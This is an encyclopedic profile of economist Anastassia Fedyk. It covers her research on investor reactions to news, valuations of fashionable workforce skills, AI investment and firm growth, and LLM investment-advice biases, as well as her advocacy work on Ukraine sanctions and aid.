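# Anastassia Fedyk: finance economist, researcher on AI in firms, and public commentator

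## Career and public work

Anastassia Fedyk is a finance economist at the Haas School of Business of the University of California, Berkeley. She studies how investors react to information and how companies change when they adopt new technology, especially artificial intelligence. Economists and politicians disagree about whether AI will replace workers, make firms more productive or let a few large companies dominate whole industries, and much of the debate relies on forecasts. Fedyk and three co-authors identified which firms hired AI specialists in the 2010s and tracked how those firms fared afterwards. They found that sales and employment grew at these firms, although many people had expected layoffs. Fedyk also publicly advocates for Ukraine on sanctions and foreign aid.

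As a high-school student in the Berkeley area, Fedyk attended seminars in the university's economics department and took her first economics class, on game theory, with the behavioral economist Matthew Rabin. She earned a degree with honors in mathematics at Princeton, choosing the subject because academic economics consists largely of proofs or statistical work with data. She then spent two years at Goldman Sachs Asset Management, in a group that traded by algorithm. In a late 2024 interview, Discovering Academia's *Anastassia Fedyk*, she said that half the job was research into the systematic factors on which the group traded, and the other half was portfolio management, which mostly meant checking that the code had run properly. She left because she works best when nobody restricts what she may study.

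Fedyk earned her doctorate in business economics at Harvard, where the business school and the economics department run the program jointly. Students take the usual doctoral courses in microeconomics, macroeconomics and econometrics (the statistics of economic data) before specializing. Fedyk regards the degree as practically equivalent to Harvard's economics PhD, with somewhat more resources from the business school. Her fields were behavioral economics, corporate finance and contract theory, the mathematical study of how agreements shape people's incentives. She had thought of becoming a theorist but ended up working with data.

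She joined Haas in 2018 and has taught the introductory finance course for MBA students there. Poets&Quants' *2023 Best 40-Under-40 MBA Professors* credits her with bringing more sustainability material into the core finance curriculum, and lists a National Science Foundation grant and five best-paper awards. In January 2026 Fedyk described herself as an assistant professor of finance and the Barbara & Gerson Bakar Faculty Fellow.

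### Co-authors and terms

Fedyk works with three collaborators on AI and firms. Tania Babina is an associate professor of finance at the University of Maryland's Smith School of Business (Pizzolato 2026, *Are fears of AI taking jobs overblown?*). Alex He, also a finance economist, was at Maryland when the group's main paper came out. James Hodson, her most frequent collaborator, runs the AI for Good Foundation, a US charity where Fedyk is chief economist. He and Fedyk have also written together on stock-market news, the value of employees' skills, and auditing.

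Fedyk lists four papers on AI in firms. The main one is *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* (2024). The others are *Artificial intelligence and firms' systematic risk* (working paper, June 2024), *Artificial intelligence makes firm operating performance less volatile* (2025) and *Firm investments in artificial intelligence technologies and changes in workforce composition*, forthcoming in a National Bureau of Economic Research volume. In July 2025 she and Babina wrote *The effects of AI on firms and workers* for the Brookings Institution.

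Behavioral finance is the study of how psychological biases affect investors, managers and prices. Fedyk divides it into two halves, as economists divide finance itself. One half concerns asset prices, where behavioral economists look for mispricing, such as a stock that jumps on news everybody has already read. The other concerns decisions inside companies, and a typical subject is the overconfident chief executive. Much of her early research dealt with professional investors, who share biases that people usually attribute to amateurs.

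Human capital, the skills and knowledge of a firm's workers, does not appear on balance sheets, so Fedyk and her co-authors infer it from resumes and job postings. They look at who works where, in which years, and with what skills.

Researchers in this field usually report the effect of a one-standard-deviation difference. The standard deviation measures how widely firms are spread around their average, so this is a typical gap between firms. In a bell-shaped distribution, a firm one standard deviation above the average ranks higher than about 84 percent of all firms. Fedyk reports, for example, that a firm's sales grow about 2 percent a year faster when its AI investment (the change in the share of its employees who work with AI) is one standard deviation higher. This unit is convenient because AI specialists make up something like a tenth of a percent of the staff at a typical company,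 so a result stated per ten percentage points would apply to almost no company.

If firms with more AI specialists grow faster, the specialists may have caused the growth, but the correlation alone doesn't show that. A company whose sales are already rising has money to hire specialists, and good managers may improve both hiring and sales. Checking which came first helps only in part, since managers who expect growth will hire ahead of it. Economists therefore look for differences in hiring that are unrelated to a firm's own prospects, and how far to trust a result depends largely on how well they do this.

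### The AI for Good Foundation

The foundation dates from 2015. According to Fedyk, companies were then spending most of their AI budgets on uses like better-targeted advertising, and the founders wanted to show that the same methods could serve social ends such as raising crop yields or diagnosing disease. They organized the work around the United Nations' Sustainable Development Goals, which include targets on hunger, health and climate. The foundation is too small to solve such problems itself, so it builds pilots and hopes that companies or governments will scale them up. For food security, for example, it ran workshops with IBM and agricultural firms to collect research on allocating crops.

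Policy advice is a large part of the foundation's work. When Ethiopia asked for an AI policy, the foundation wrote a broader one on digital technology, because the country first needed the infrastructure that AI depends on. The foundation has also run an incubator for new ventures with social aims.

Since 2022 the foundation has devoted much of its effort to Ukraine. One platform, called LifeForce or MySyla, lets people request food, medicine or shelter. It automatically checks that the need is real (for example, that the person is elderly or poor) and passes the request to a volunteer organization. It also directs people who can pay to their local pharmacy, so that free supplies do not put the pharmacy out of business. According to posts by Economists for Ukraine (2025), the foundation's policy group, the platform became an app in April 2025. In the same posts, the group asks for money for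 underground education centers in Kharkiv, where children can learn during the bombing. Another site, Svidok, collects war diaries from ordinary Ukrainians. The foundation uses AI to identify likely fakes and possible evidence of war crimes in the diaries, and works with Ukraine's prosecutor general and the International Criminal Court.

In late 2024, Fedyk said that the aid platform had thousands of regular users, that the diaries received about 100,000 views a month, and that dozens of investigations had used them. These are the foundation's own figures, and they cover use, which is easier to measure than how many people got help they would otherwise have missed.

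### Sanctions and frozen assets

Fedyk co-founded Economists for Ukraine, a network of more than 400 economists that is part of the foundation and describes itself as a non-partisan think tank. Its members write on sanctions, reconstruction and the Ukrainian budget, and several of its leaders also belong to an international working group on sanctions at Stanford. Fedyk acknowledges that this work takes effect slowly. She says the group writes a recommendation and repeats it in opinion pieces, and governments adopt parts of it over years.

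Most of Fedyk's proposals on sanctions are meant to close loopholes. Western technology still reaches Russia through countries such as Kazakhstan and Turkey, which buy more than they need and resell the surplus. Fedyk would cap exports to those countries at their 2021 level. Each would then have to choose between supplying its own people and supplying Russia, and would presumably re-export far less. She also argues that technology companies should have disabled their products inside Russia in March 2022 instead of only ending new sales, and that the United States should designate Russia a state sponsor of terrorism, which would make even indirect dealings with it more costly. Asked whether the existing sanctions work, she pointed to how much Russians complain about them. This is weak evidence, because the complaints show that sanctions hurt Russians but not that they make the war harder to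 fight.

Western governments froze Russian state assets after the invasion and have so far been more willing to spend the interest than the principal. Fedyk wants them to use the principal as well, in proportion to the damage recorded in an official registry, so that further destruction costs Russia more. The usual objection is that other governments and investors would doubt the safety of their own holdings in dollars or euros. In the Kent Clark Center's *Funding Ukraine*, the University of Chicago's panel of economists considered both this risk and the politics. Weighted by confidence, 65 percent of the panel agreed that seizing the assets would substantially raise Western voters' approval of support for Ukraine, and 15 percent disagreed. That result does not address the objection about foreign governments and investors.

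*Divesting under pressure* (2023), a paper by Fedyk and Tetyana Balyuk in the *Journal of Comparative Economics*, examines US firms' exit from Russia in response to the war. A companion column from July 2023 describes Western firms' departures as voluntary steps beyond what sanctions required. This research is the closest of Fedyk's work on Ukraine to her academic field because it concerns managers' decisions.

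### What US aid was worth

On February 24, 2025, three years after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine began, Economists for Ukraine (2025) published an estimate that US military aid had been worth $18.3 billion. The US government put it at more than $60 billion. *Analysts* (2025), from the Ukrainian business news service UBN, gives the government's figure as $65.9 billion.

| Part of US military aid | Stated amount | Estimated value to Ukraine |
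|---|---|---|
| Weapons from US stocks | $31 billion | $12.5 billion |
| Grants to buy new US weapons and services | $12.1 billion | $5.5 billion |
| Transfers through allies, mainly Poland | about $20 billion | $0.34 billion |

The largest dollar amount of directly supplied aid came from existing American weapons stocks, which the president can send abroad under a power the White House had used 55 times. The researchers reduced the value of each weapon system for age, depreciation and its rate of failure in battle. Depreciation spreads the cost of a purchase over its useful life, so in the simplest version, a $1 million vehicle with a twenty-year life is worth $500,000 after ten years. Much of the equipment had already left service, and the US military would have had to pay to dispose of it. American restrictions on how Ukraine could use the weapons lowered their value further. The researchers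 also reduced the value of new weapons for late delivery and similar restrictions.

Hodson presented the findings in Brussels in July 2025 with Daniel Gros, an economist at Bocconi University. According to Brussels Signal's *US recycling old unsafe equipment for Ukraine* (2025), Hodson said some of the equipment had up to eight times the failure risk that NATO standards allow. Gros added that most of it was worth nothing under the Pentagon's own depreciation rules and that the US had sometimes declared the same item more than once.

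DeCamp reported that the Pentagon had already admitted that the armed services often valued donated weapons at replacement cost instead of depreciated value, an error of $6.2 billion. Economists for Ukraine went further, because depreciated value does not account for weapons that malfunction.

The group added $32.6 billion in support for Ukraine's budget to its estimate of military aid. Nearly all of this support reimbursed documented expenses such as pensions and public salaries. The total of $50.9 billion over three years is about $17 billion a year, or 0.25 percent of the 2024 federal budget. It is well under half of the $119.7 billion that the BBC had quoted from the Kiel Institute, a German research center that tracks aid to Ukraine. The group's estimate for military aid alone is less than a third of the official figure.

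In Vilni Media's *The Myth of Hundreds of Billions* (2025), representatives of the group called most existing figures "highly inflated". The Kiel Institute put US military aid at 64 billion euros in a release carried by the German science news service idw. The think tank Defense Priorities holds that two very different totals can both be correct if they measure aid differently. That seems right here, and it limits what the group's estimate can prove. A ban on firing a missile into Russia makes the missile less useful to Ukraine but saves the American taxpayer nothing. If the army gives away an old armored vehicle with a book value of zero and buys a new one earlier than planned, the expense is still real, and the old vehicle may still protect its occupants from shrapnel. When Fedyk and Hodson summarized the study in March 2025, their title used the word "cost" for US aid, while the group's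 press release used "economic value". The second term fits the method much better. An academic version, *A HIMARS in the hand is worth two in the bush* (named after an American rocket launcher), is forthcoming in the journal *Economic Modelling*.

In an October 2025 article in the Taipei Times, Fedyk and two co-authors of that paper, Yuriy Gorodnichenko of Berkeley and VoxUkraine editor Ilona Sologoub, argued that donors were also paying for the wrong things. They put international financial assistance since the invasion at $145 billion, all reserved for non-military purposes. Russia spent $149 billion on its military in 2024 and Ukraine $65 billion, and Ukraine reportedly used only a third of its capacity to build drones, for lack of money. They single out a rebate on domestic products that had cost 4 billion hryvnia since October 2024, enough for about 276,000 small attack drones. They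 want donors to fund defense directly and leave social programs to Ukrainian taxes, which would also give Kyiv a reason to collect taxes better.

When a donor pays Ukraine's pensions, the government can spend its own revenue on the army, but only if it would have spent at least as much on civilian purposes anyway. Beyond that point, the aid pays for extra civilian programs. The examples of new social spending that Fedyk and her coauthors give suggest that Ukraine had reached that point, though a 4 billion hryvnia program is small beside a defense budget that rose by hundreds of billions. They would also spend any loan financed from frozen Russian assets on weapons first. A year earlier, Fedyk had wanted those assets to pay for repairing war damage.

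## Research on how investors judge news, skills and AI advice

Fedyk thinks professional investors share amateurs' biases, a view she bases mostly on studies of how they read the news. She told Discovering Academia that the traders at Goldman Sachs are "still people." This matters for stock prices because economists have usually counted on professionals to correct everyone else's mistakes. If amateurs pay too much for a stock, a well-informed fund can sell it until the price falls back. That correction is less reliable if the fund's managers misread the same news.

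### Three slots on a screen

When Fedyk collected her data, more than 300,000 finance professionals subscribed to the Bloomberg terminal, a computer service for market data and news. New headlines on its news screen push older ones down and soon out of sight. Bloomberg's editors can pin up to three stories at the top, where they usually stay for half an hour to an hour. Simply comparing pinned and unpinned stories would reveal little about the effect of position, because the editors pin the most important news.

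Fedyk (2024), in *Front-Page News*, avoided this problem by using a natural experiment in which a story's placement depended partly on chance. The editors used two labels for important news. Stories with the higher label always got a slot, while stories with the second label got one only if a slot was free when they were released. Two stories with the second label could therefore be placed differently because of what else had come out that hour. In examples from Fedyk's 2017 draft of the paper, a story about a new E. coli outbreak at Chipotle got a slot, but one about T-Mobile's plan to reject a $15 billion offer did not.

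In the first ten minutes, pinned stories drew 240 percent more trading and 176 percent larger price moves than unpinned stories of the same rank. Prices fully reflected the pinned news within an hour. The unpinned news took more than two days to have the same effect.

Fedyk tested whether investors reacted faster to pinned stories simply because they were less busy, since pinned slots come free mainly when there is little other big news. She compared unpinned stories from quiet and busy periods, and those from quiet periods drew, if anything, weaker reactions. She also showed 150 finance professionals headlines without their positions. They chose the pinned story as the more important one 48 percent of the time, about what guessing would produce, although they could tell the editors' two ranks apart somewhat better than chance.

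Investors could also have taken a pinned slot as a sign that the story mattered more, but the draft has evidence against this. Stories labeled as more important moved prices more immediately but led to no extra drift afterwards, whereas pinning a story kept prices moving for about 45 minutes, roughly as long as the story stayed on the screen.

Only subscribers see the slots, so the delay presumably comes from professionals. This is a different failing from misjudging the news, since starting at the top of the screen is sensible for someone who faces thousands of headlines. Few people would dispute that professionals have limited attention, but it is surprising how long a public story on their main news service can take to affect the price.

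A trader could in principle trade on the unpinned stories and wait for prices to adjust. Fedyk estimated the profit and considers it small, especially after trading costs, because few stories qualify. *The Inefficient Pricing of News*, which uses the text of news articles in general, reports profitable monthly strategies with risk-adjusted returns similar to those of many known market anomalies. The two results are compatible because the first concerns only three slots on one screen, a small part of how markets absorb news.

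### Old news in new combinations

Investors also react to things they should already know. On October 3, 2012, one news service reported that the drug company Celgene would collaborate with a smaller firm, VentiRx. Bloomberg News reported that Celgene would hold an exclusive option to buy VentiRx. A third service, Briefing.com, combined both facts in one story. Readers of the first two stories learned nothing from the third, but to notice this they had to remember both and match each to half of the new one. In the 2019 draft of *When Can the Market Identify Old News?*, Fedyk and Hodson call such a story a recombination. A reprint repeats a single earlier story and is easier to spot.

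To see whether professionals notice the difference, they recruited 41 people, most of them from banks, investment firms and hedge funds. Each participant read 40 headlines, half of them about an invented company, and had ten seconds to rate the newness of each on a seven-point scale. The five most accurate won $90. In both reprints and recombinations, an average of 81 percent of the words came from earlier headlines. Participants rated truly new headlines 4.52 on average, recombinations 3.03 and reprints 2.61. Of those who finished, 72 percent rated recombinations as newer than reprints.

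The professionals recognized both kinds of old news as old, and recombination raised their ratings by less than half a point. With so few participants, the difference is only just statistically significant. The experiment also had no comparison group of amateurs, so it can show that professionals are susceptible to the error, but not that they are as susceptible as amateurs.

The evidence from prices is much larger. In *When can the market identify old news?*, Fedyk and Hodson (2023) used 17 million articles from the Bloomberg terminal. In the draft, they compared each article's words with those of articles about the same company from the previous three days. An article counted as old if the five most similar of these contained at least 60 percent of its words. They classed an old article as a reprint if a single earlier article contained at least 80 percent of the old material, and as a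 recombination otherwise. When an extra 10 percent of a company's stories were recombinations instead of reprints, its stock moved by a further 0.13 percentage points on the next trading day.

These price moves tended to reverse over the following one to two weeks, which is the best reason to call them mistakes. A story that combines two known facts could be useful if investors had not seen how the facts fit together, but then the price change should last.

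Between 2001 and 2014, reactions to old news in general shrank, while the extra reaction to recombinations grew from roughly nothing to 0.18 percentage points. Investors had apparently learned to ignore copied news but not recombined news. The data end well before language models made it easy to check a story against everything published earlier, so the effect may be smaller today. Price data also do not identify who was trading, so some of the error may come from amateurs, who trade on stale news too.

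Better evidence that professionals resemble amateurs comes from experiments by Peter Andre and colleagues, which Klement describes in *Only academics believe in efficient*. Participants received company news that was four weeks old and predicted the stock's future return. Most academics left their forecasts unchanged, reasoning that the price would already reflect the news. Financial professionals and retail investors changed theirs. AlphaGalileo's *Good news, false expectations?* attributes the disagreement to different ideas of how news affects later returns. Many people expect a company that will earn more to be a better investment and overlook that its shares already cost more. Fedyk and Hodson studied a different error, the failure to spot old news. Investors who do spot it can still go wrong if they think it is worth trading on. The experiments nonetheless support Fedyk's general position,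 and they compare the groups directly.

Something similar seems to happen in the market as a whole. In Knowledge at Wharton's *What if investors aren't processing information as efficiently as we've assumed?*, Jessica Wachter describes a pattern tied to the earnings calendar. In the first month of each quarter, investors get their first news of how companies did, and the second month largely repeats that news. Market returns in the first month tend to continue in the second, and the second month's returns tend to reverse at the start of the next quarter.

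In an experiment outside finance, reported in *Asymmetric naïveté* (2025), Fedyk asked people to predict how much work they and others would want to do when the time came. They predicted other people's procrastination accurately but underestimated their own.

### Paying for fashionable skills

Overreactions to old news fade within weeks, but in *Trading on Talent* (2023), Fedyk and Hodson found signs of an investor mistake that lasts for years. They studied what happens to companies whose employees have the technical skills that are popular at the time.

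Fedyk and Hodson's data came from the resumes of about 37 million employees of US public companies. People describe their skills in their own words, and these resumes contained more than 200,000 different terms. The 2020 draft of *Trading on Talent* explains that the researchers sorted the terms by topic modeling, a statistical method that finds groups of terms that tend to occur together. For example, people who list the programming language Java often list the database language SQL, so both belong to a group the researchers named software engineering. They used 44 such groups, or skill sets, and assigned each person the two that best fit their resume. They then calculated the share of employees with each skill set for each company and month.

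Five of the skill sets are technical and useful in any industry: information technology (IT), mobile networks, software engineering, web development and data analysis. A company whose share of IT staff was one standard deviation higher had a 2.2 percent higher Tobin's q, the ratio of its market value to the value of its assets. Its stock then returned about 0.1 percentage points a month less than expected, or roughly 1.2 points a year. All five skill sets were associated with high valuations and weak later returns. Companies with more of these skills did not become more profitable, and in the draft an unusual inflow of data analysts predicted disappointing earnings over the next two quarters.

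Low returns do not prove that investors overpaid, because investors accept lower returns on safer stocks. In the draft, safety may explain a similar result for communication skills such as social media, since companies strong in these skills did relatively well around the 2008 recession. Among technical skills, IT and mobile networks were associated with high valuations and poor returns in the early 2000s, when they were new and popular, but not in the 2010s. For data analysis, software engineering and web development, the pattern appeared only in the 2010s. Overvaluation of fashionable skills explains these shifts better than safety does, although the sample ends in 2016 and covers only two periods of fashionable skills.

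Fedyk holds both investors and managers partly responsible. Job postings in software development more than tripled between 2010 and 2016, while the number of new computer science graduates grew by only about half. She suspects companies filled the gap with people who had taken an online course and called themselves data analysts. Managers also enjoy running a bigger company with the latest technology, a motive economists call empire building. None of this shows which investors overpaid, so the study supports her position on professionals only indirectly.

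Fedyk's AI research found that companies that hired AI specialists grew faster, which seems to conflict with *Trading on Talent*, but she sees no contradiction. *Trading on Talent* did not measure how good people were at the skills they listed, and anyone can put Python on a resume. The AI studies count only people whose jobs, patents or publications show that they work with AI, a group about as small as a company's patent-holding inventors.

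This is plausible, but she and Hodson did not measure the quality of the technical workers, so poor quality remains a guess about why those companies disappointed. Job titles are also easy to inflate once AI is in fashion. The difference in outcomes makes the findings easier to reconcile. *Trading on Talent* is about profits and stock returns, while the AI result is mainly about growth in sales and employment. A company can grow quickly without becoming more profitable, and even a successful company is a poor investment for someone who paid too much for its shares. Growth at companies that invest in AI is therefore not evidence that investors value them correctly. Fedyk's answer would be more convincing if data analysts who met the same strict standard were also found to benefit their employers.

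### AI as an investment adviser

Automated services already advise many small investors, and language models could make such advice cheaper and more personal. But these models learn from existing text, and women, older people and people with low incomes have historically invested less in stocks. In *AI and Perception Biases in Investments* (2024), Fedyk and her Berkeley colleagues Ali Kakhbod, Peiyao Li and Ulrike Malmendier tested whether a model can represent these groups' preferences. The figures here come from the August 2025 draft.

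In October 2023 and March 2024, the researchers surveyed 1,272 Americans. Participants rated stocks, bonds and cash from 1 to 5, explained each rating, and then chose between each pair. The researchers put the same questions to OpenAI's GPT-4 in 1,350 runs, treating each as a simulated respondent. In 150 runs, they gave the model no personal details. In the other 1,200, they specified a gender, an age above or below 39 and an income above or below $54,000, with 150 runs for each of the eight combinations.

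When the model was given no personal details, its ratings most resembled those of young people with high incomes in 83 percent of runs, although this group makes up less than 30 percent of the population. To find out why, the researchers showed the model a few sample answers with the usual ratings reversed, so that young high earners disliked growth investments. The model then favored low-growth investments too, so it was apparently imitating young high earners rather than simply favoring stocks.

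Once the prompt included demographics, the average ratings of the simulated groups correlated with those of the human groups at about 0.7, where 1 would be a perfect match. The researchers' conclusion that the bias disappears is too strong, because the correlation covers only 24 averages (three assets for each of eight groups) and may partly reflect agreement between people and the model on which assets are better overall. More convincingly, the model reproduced specific differences between groups, such as men's higher ratings for stocks, and its explanations linked ratings to risk and return almost exactly as people's did. These comparisons all use group averages, which limits what they show about advising individuals.

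It is also unclear how closely an AI adviser should imitate its clients. If a woman avoids stocks because nobody has explained them to her, a model that predicts her preference and recommends cash will leave her no better off. Fedyk and her co-authors acknowledge that understanding investors and improving their decisions are separate tasks, and their last experiment begins to address the second. It tests whether preferences are transitive, meaning that someone who prefers stocks to bonds and bonds to cash should also prefer stocks to cash. The model's rankings were transitive in 98.7 percent of cases and people's in 84.4 percent. Most human violations came from people who were indifferent between at least two options, often because they knew little about investing. An adviser could use such answers to find out who needs an explanation. The model's consistency is less useful, because a consistent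 ranking can still be wrong for the client.

GPT-4, released in 2023, is now an old model. In *Behavioral Economics of AI*, Bini, Cong and colleagues (2026) tested several families of models on psychology and economics experiments designed for people. Larger or more advanced models gave more humanlike answers about preferences, while their answers about facts and probabilities were often rational. Telling the models to decide rationally reduced their biases. If the trend toward humanlike preferences holds, a newer model should imitate clients at least as well as GPT-4 did, but it may also copy more of their mistakes.

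Consistent answers and sensible explanations may not be enough either. *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong* (Zheng, 2026) reports an experiment in which eight OpenAI models repeatedly chose between a bond that always paid $3 and a stock that either gained or lost $10. Before each choice, they saw an unrelated picture, such as a sports scene. Cheerful pictures made them 16.8 percentage points more likely to choose the stock than gloomy pictures did, yet their estimates of the stock's chances stayed close to correct. The GPT-5 models were less susceptible than the older ones. A client's chat history can also contain irrelevant material, so anyone who tests an AI adviser should check what it recommends as well as how it explains itself.

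## How AI investment relates to firm growth

Fedyk and her co-authors Babina, He and Hodson argue that AI helped American firms grow between 2010 and 2018, mainly by helping them create new products and improve existing ones. They found no measurable gain in productivity in those years.

Babina, Fedyk and colleagues (2024) base their findings in *Artificial intelligence, firm growth, and product innovation* on 1,052 US public companies. They left the technology sector out of the main analysis because they wanted to study firms that use AI rather than invent it.

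### Counting AI workers

To identify AI workers, the co-authors began with about 180 million US job postings, which carry tags for some 15,000 skills. Each skill gets a score:

score = postings that list the skill and also mention a core AI skill ÷ all postings that list the skill

The core skills are artificial intelligence, machine learning, computer vision and natural language processing (software that handles human language). TensorFlow, a Google software library for machine learning, scores 0.9 because nine in ten postings that ask for it also mention a core skill. Snow removal scores 0. *Measuring Firms' Technology Use with Employees' Job Data* (Babina, Fedyk and colleagues, 2021) gives the programming language Python only 0.12, because most people who write Python don't work on AI.

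The co-authors then searched resumes covering about 64 percent of the US workforce for the 67 highest-scoring terms. They counted a person as an AI worker in a given year if one of the terms appeared in the person's job title or description, or in a patent, publication or award from about that time. They measured a firm's AI investment as the change in these workers' share of its US employees.

If a retailer with a constant 10,000 US employees had four AI workers in 2010 and 30 in 2018, their share of its workforce would rise from 0.04 to 0.30 percent. That increase of 0.26 percentage points is one standard deviation in the sample that Fedyk and her co-authors later used to study risk, so at a firm this size, 26 additional AI workers separate a heavy investor from an average one. The median public firm added none. Because a few firms did most of the hiring, Fedyk and her co-authors also compared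 groups, and found that the top quarter of investors increased their sales by 31 percent more than the rest.

A second version of the measure uses only job postings. It averages the scores of all the skills in a posting and counts the job as AI-related if the average exceeds 0.1. One posting in the 2021 slides lists machine learning (1), text mining (0.63), MapReduce (0.29), Hadoop (0.21), data mining (0.16), software engineering (0.04), research (0.01) and communication (0). The average is 0.29, so the job counts as AI-related. Unlike postings, which show whom a firm wanted to hire, resumes show who actually joined it, including people who came through an acquisition. The main results are similar with either version.

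### More sales and more staff

Over the eight years, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI investment was associated with 19.5 percent more sales, 18.1 percent more employment and 22.3 percent higher market value. The estimates compare firms in the same sector and adjust for size, age, cash holdings and local labor markets in 2010. The market value figure needs the most caution because Fedyk has also found evidence that investors overpay for fashionable skills.

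Sales and employment rose by similar percentages, so sales per worker barely changed. If two firms would each have had $100 million in sales and 1,000 workers in 2018, but one invested more in AI, that firm would instead have $119.5 million in sales and 1,181 workers. Its sales per worker would be about $101,200 instead of $100,000, a gain of 1.2 percent over eight years. The co-authors' direct estimate is 1.3 percent, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. Operating expenses rose by 19.1 percent, nearly as much as sales, and a broader productivity measure that also accounts for capital did not change.

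The co-authors found no measurable gain in sales per worker, but the margin of error runs from about -3 to +6 percent, so a gain of half a percent a year could have escaped notice. Sales are also measured in dollars, so a firm that made more units per worker and cut its prices would look no more productive. The co-authors checked for this by looking at markups and found no change.

Another possibility is that productivity gains arrive late. Firms may first spend years reorganizing and training people, which costs money without adding to sales. The co-authors found that AI investment in 2010–2014 did not predict productivity growth through 2018. Their test allowed only a few years for gains to appear, and they accept that efficiency gains may still come later.

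They also warn against treating the growth figures as the return on hiring a few specialists. New products need capital and other staff too, so a firm that hired 26 AI workers and changed nothing else should not expect 19.5 percent more sales.

### Did AI cause the growth?

Year-by-year data show that sales at firms that invested in AI began to grow faster than sales at other firms two to three years after the investment. In the two years before it, the investing firms had grown no faster than the others. Past growth therefore probably does not explain the AI hiring, but expected growth still could.

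To address that problem, the co-authors use an instrument, something that affects a firm's growth only by changing how much it invests in AI. Their instrument relies on the scarcity of AI specialists in the 2010s. Firms tend to recruit from the same few universities, and some of these happened to be strong in AI research before companies took much interest in it. When demand rose sharply around 2012, firms with ties to those universities could hire specialists more easily.

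The co-authors classed a university as strong in AI if it ranked in the top 5 percent by number of AI researchers in 2005–2009. A firm's exposure is the share of its science and engineering staff in 2010 who had graduated from such universities. Exposure predicts later AI hiring well. The co-authors estimated the effect of AI investment using only the part that exposure predicts. With all controls included, a one-standard-deviation rise in AI investment led to 32 percent more sales and 33 percent more employment. These estimates are larger than the simple ones but much less precise, with a confidence interval for sales of about 2 to 61 percent.

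The instrument fails if ties to these universities helped firms in some other way. Their graduates may be more capable in general, or may have brought other skills that became valuable at the same time, such as cloud computing. Fedyk and her co-authors adjust for ties to universities strong in computer science and to the ten highest-ranked universities. They also show that, before 2010, exposed firms were not growing faster or increasing their recruitment from these universities. These are good checks, but the two that use pre-2010 data would miss an advantage that first appeared later. The adjustment for prestige is also narrow, since many well-regarded universities rank below the top ten.

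Another difficulty is that graduates who know AI may also persuade their employers to buy AI software. The instrument would then capture the effect of AI in general, and the number of specialists would only roughly indicate how much AI a firm uses.

### Products and processes

The evidence for product innovation comes mostly from trademarks and patents. Firms register trademarks when a new product or service is ready to sell. A one-standard-deviation rise in AI investment was associated with about 13 percent more trademarks and 24 percent more product patents (patents in which most claims concern a product). The increase in process patents, which cover ways of making things, was 1 percent and statistically indistinguishable from zero.

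The trademark result is only marginally significant. The result for changes in how firms described their products in annual reports was in the same direction but lost significance once the co-authors added controls. The evidence therefore comes mostly from product patents. The resume measure counts people as AI workers partly because they hold AI patents, so a firm that patented more AI inventions would score higher on both AI workers and product patents. This overlap probably explains little of the finding, because the job-posting measure does not use patents and gives similar results.

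Process patents are a weaker guide to process innovation because a company can keep an improvement to itself without patenting it. The co-authors' case studies include process improvements such as Caterpillar's use of AI to manage inventory and UnitedHealth's use of it in medical billing. The flat costs and flat sales per worker are better evidence that these uses had not yet saved much money.

### Larger firms and concentrated industries

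The co-authors split the firms in each sector into thirds by workforce size in 2010. The table shows the extra growth over eight years associated with a one-standard-deviation rise in AI investment.

| Size in 2010 | Sales | Employment | Market value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest third | -0.1% | -2.1% | 0.8% |
| Middle third | 18.3% | 15.7% | 17.0% |
| Largest third | 20.4% | 18.2% | 24.2% |

Babina and colleagues conclude that AI favors large firms, which have more data to train it on. But the middle third of firms by size did almost as well as the largest third, and removing the very biggest companies changed little. The main gap is between the smallest public firms and the rest. Some of that gap may come from how AI investment is measured. At a firm with 100 employees, 0.26 percentage points is about a quarter of a person, so a single AI hire counts as a very large investment.

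Industries that invested more in AI also became more concentrated. The usual measure of concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of all firms' market shares. The index is 0.25 for four equal firms and 1 for a monopoly. A one-standard-deviation rise in an industry's AI investment was associated with an increase of 0.012 in the index and 1.4 percentage points in the leading firm's market share. Both increases are modest and only marginally statistically significant after controls. Census data that include private companies show a larger increase in concentration.

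Total sales in these industries rose by 17 percent and employment by 20 percent, so the investing firms were not just taking customers from rivals in the same industry. They may have taken some from other industries, which the study could not observe. The industry comparison also lacks an instrumental variable, and the co-authors do not present it as proof that AI caused the concentration.

Concentration worries economists mainly because dominant firms can raise prices. The unchanged markups suggest that AI-investing firms had not done so by 2018. However, the co-authors report the markup result in one sentence of a footnote, without an estimate or a margin of error, so it is not conclusive.

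### When the measure is installed software

In *AI and Productivity*, a working paper from March 2026, Acharya, Shao and Xu use a different record of AI use, a commercial database of software installed at company sites. They date a firm's adoption from its first AI product, such as TensorFlow or Microsoft's Azure Machine Learning. Their sample has 2,600 nonfinancial US public firms that hold patents, of which 518 adopted AI, the earliest in 2016. They compare each year's adopters with firms that had not yet adopted AI.

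Three years after adoption, adopters filed 19.1 percent more patents than the comparison firms, which supports the link between AI and innovation. Three other results differ from those of Fedyk and her co-authors. Productivity was about 8.6 percent higher a year after adoption. Total employment did not change significantly, although firms employed more inventors. The gains in innovation were not concentrated in large firms.

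The two studies disagree less about firm size than they appear to. Acharya and colleagues tested whether large adopters gained more patents, while the 2024 study tested whether large investors gained more sales. A small firm can invent things and still lack the factories or sales force to profit from them. Acharya and colleagues also divided firms by their industry's average assets, which puts many mid-sized firms in the smaller group, and mid-sized firms also did well in the 2024 study.

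The two studies' findings on employment and productivity are harder to reconcile. Most of the 2024 study's data predate the first adoption in the newer study. The 2024 study also uses the share of AI workers, which captures intensity, while the newer one uses a firm's first installation, which treats a company that tries one tool the same as a company that builds its business on AI. The productivity gap partly reflects a decline among firms that had not adopted AI, so it overstates how much adopters improved. Still, an 8.6 percent gain weakens any general claim that AI brings growth without raising productivity.

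The two studies are also not fully independent, because Acharya and colleagues borrow the instrument based on university hiring to address cause and effect. By their count, 25 of the 44 universities strong in AI are in the national top 50 and 11 are in the top 20, so AI strength is not simply a measure of prestige. But if ties to these universities help firms in ways other than through AI investment, both studies' estimates are wrong in the same direction.

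Babina (2026) argues in *Understanding Firms' AI Efforts and Their Economic Impact* that such conflicts are to be expected because data sets on AI record different things: the invention of AI, its use, the skills a firm builds in-house, what it buys, or what investors believe about it. Fedyk and her co-authors mostly measure in-house skills, so their findings may not hold for software that anyone can buy.

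The distinction matters more now that firms buy generative AI, which produces text, images or code. If an insurer gives every employee a chatbot but has no AI workers, the resume measure would record no investment. Babina and colleagues tested a version that added mentions of about a hundred outside products, such as IBM Watson, and got similar results. They reasoned that bought software still needed in-house specialists to work well. That was plausible in 2018, but it is much less plausible for a tool that an office worker can use in a browser.

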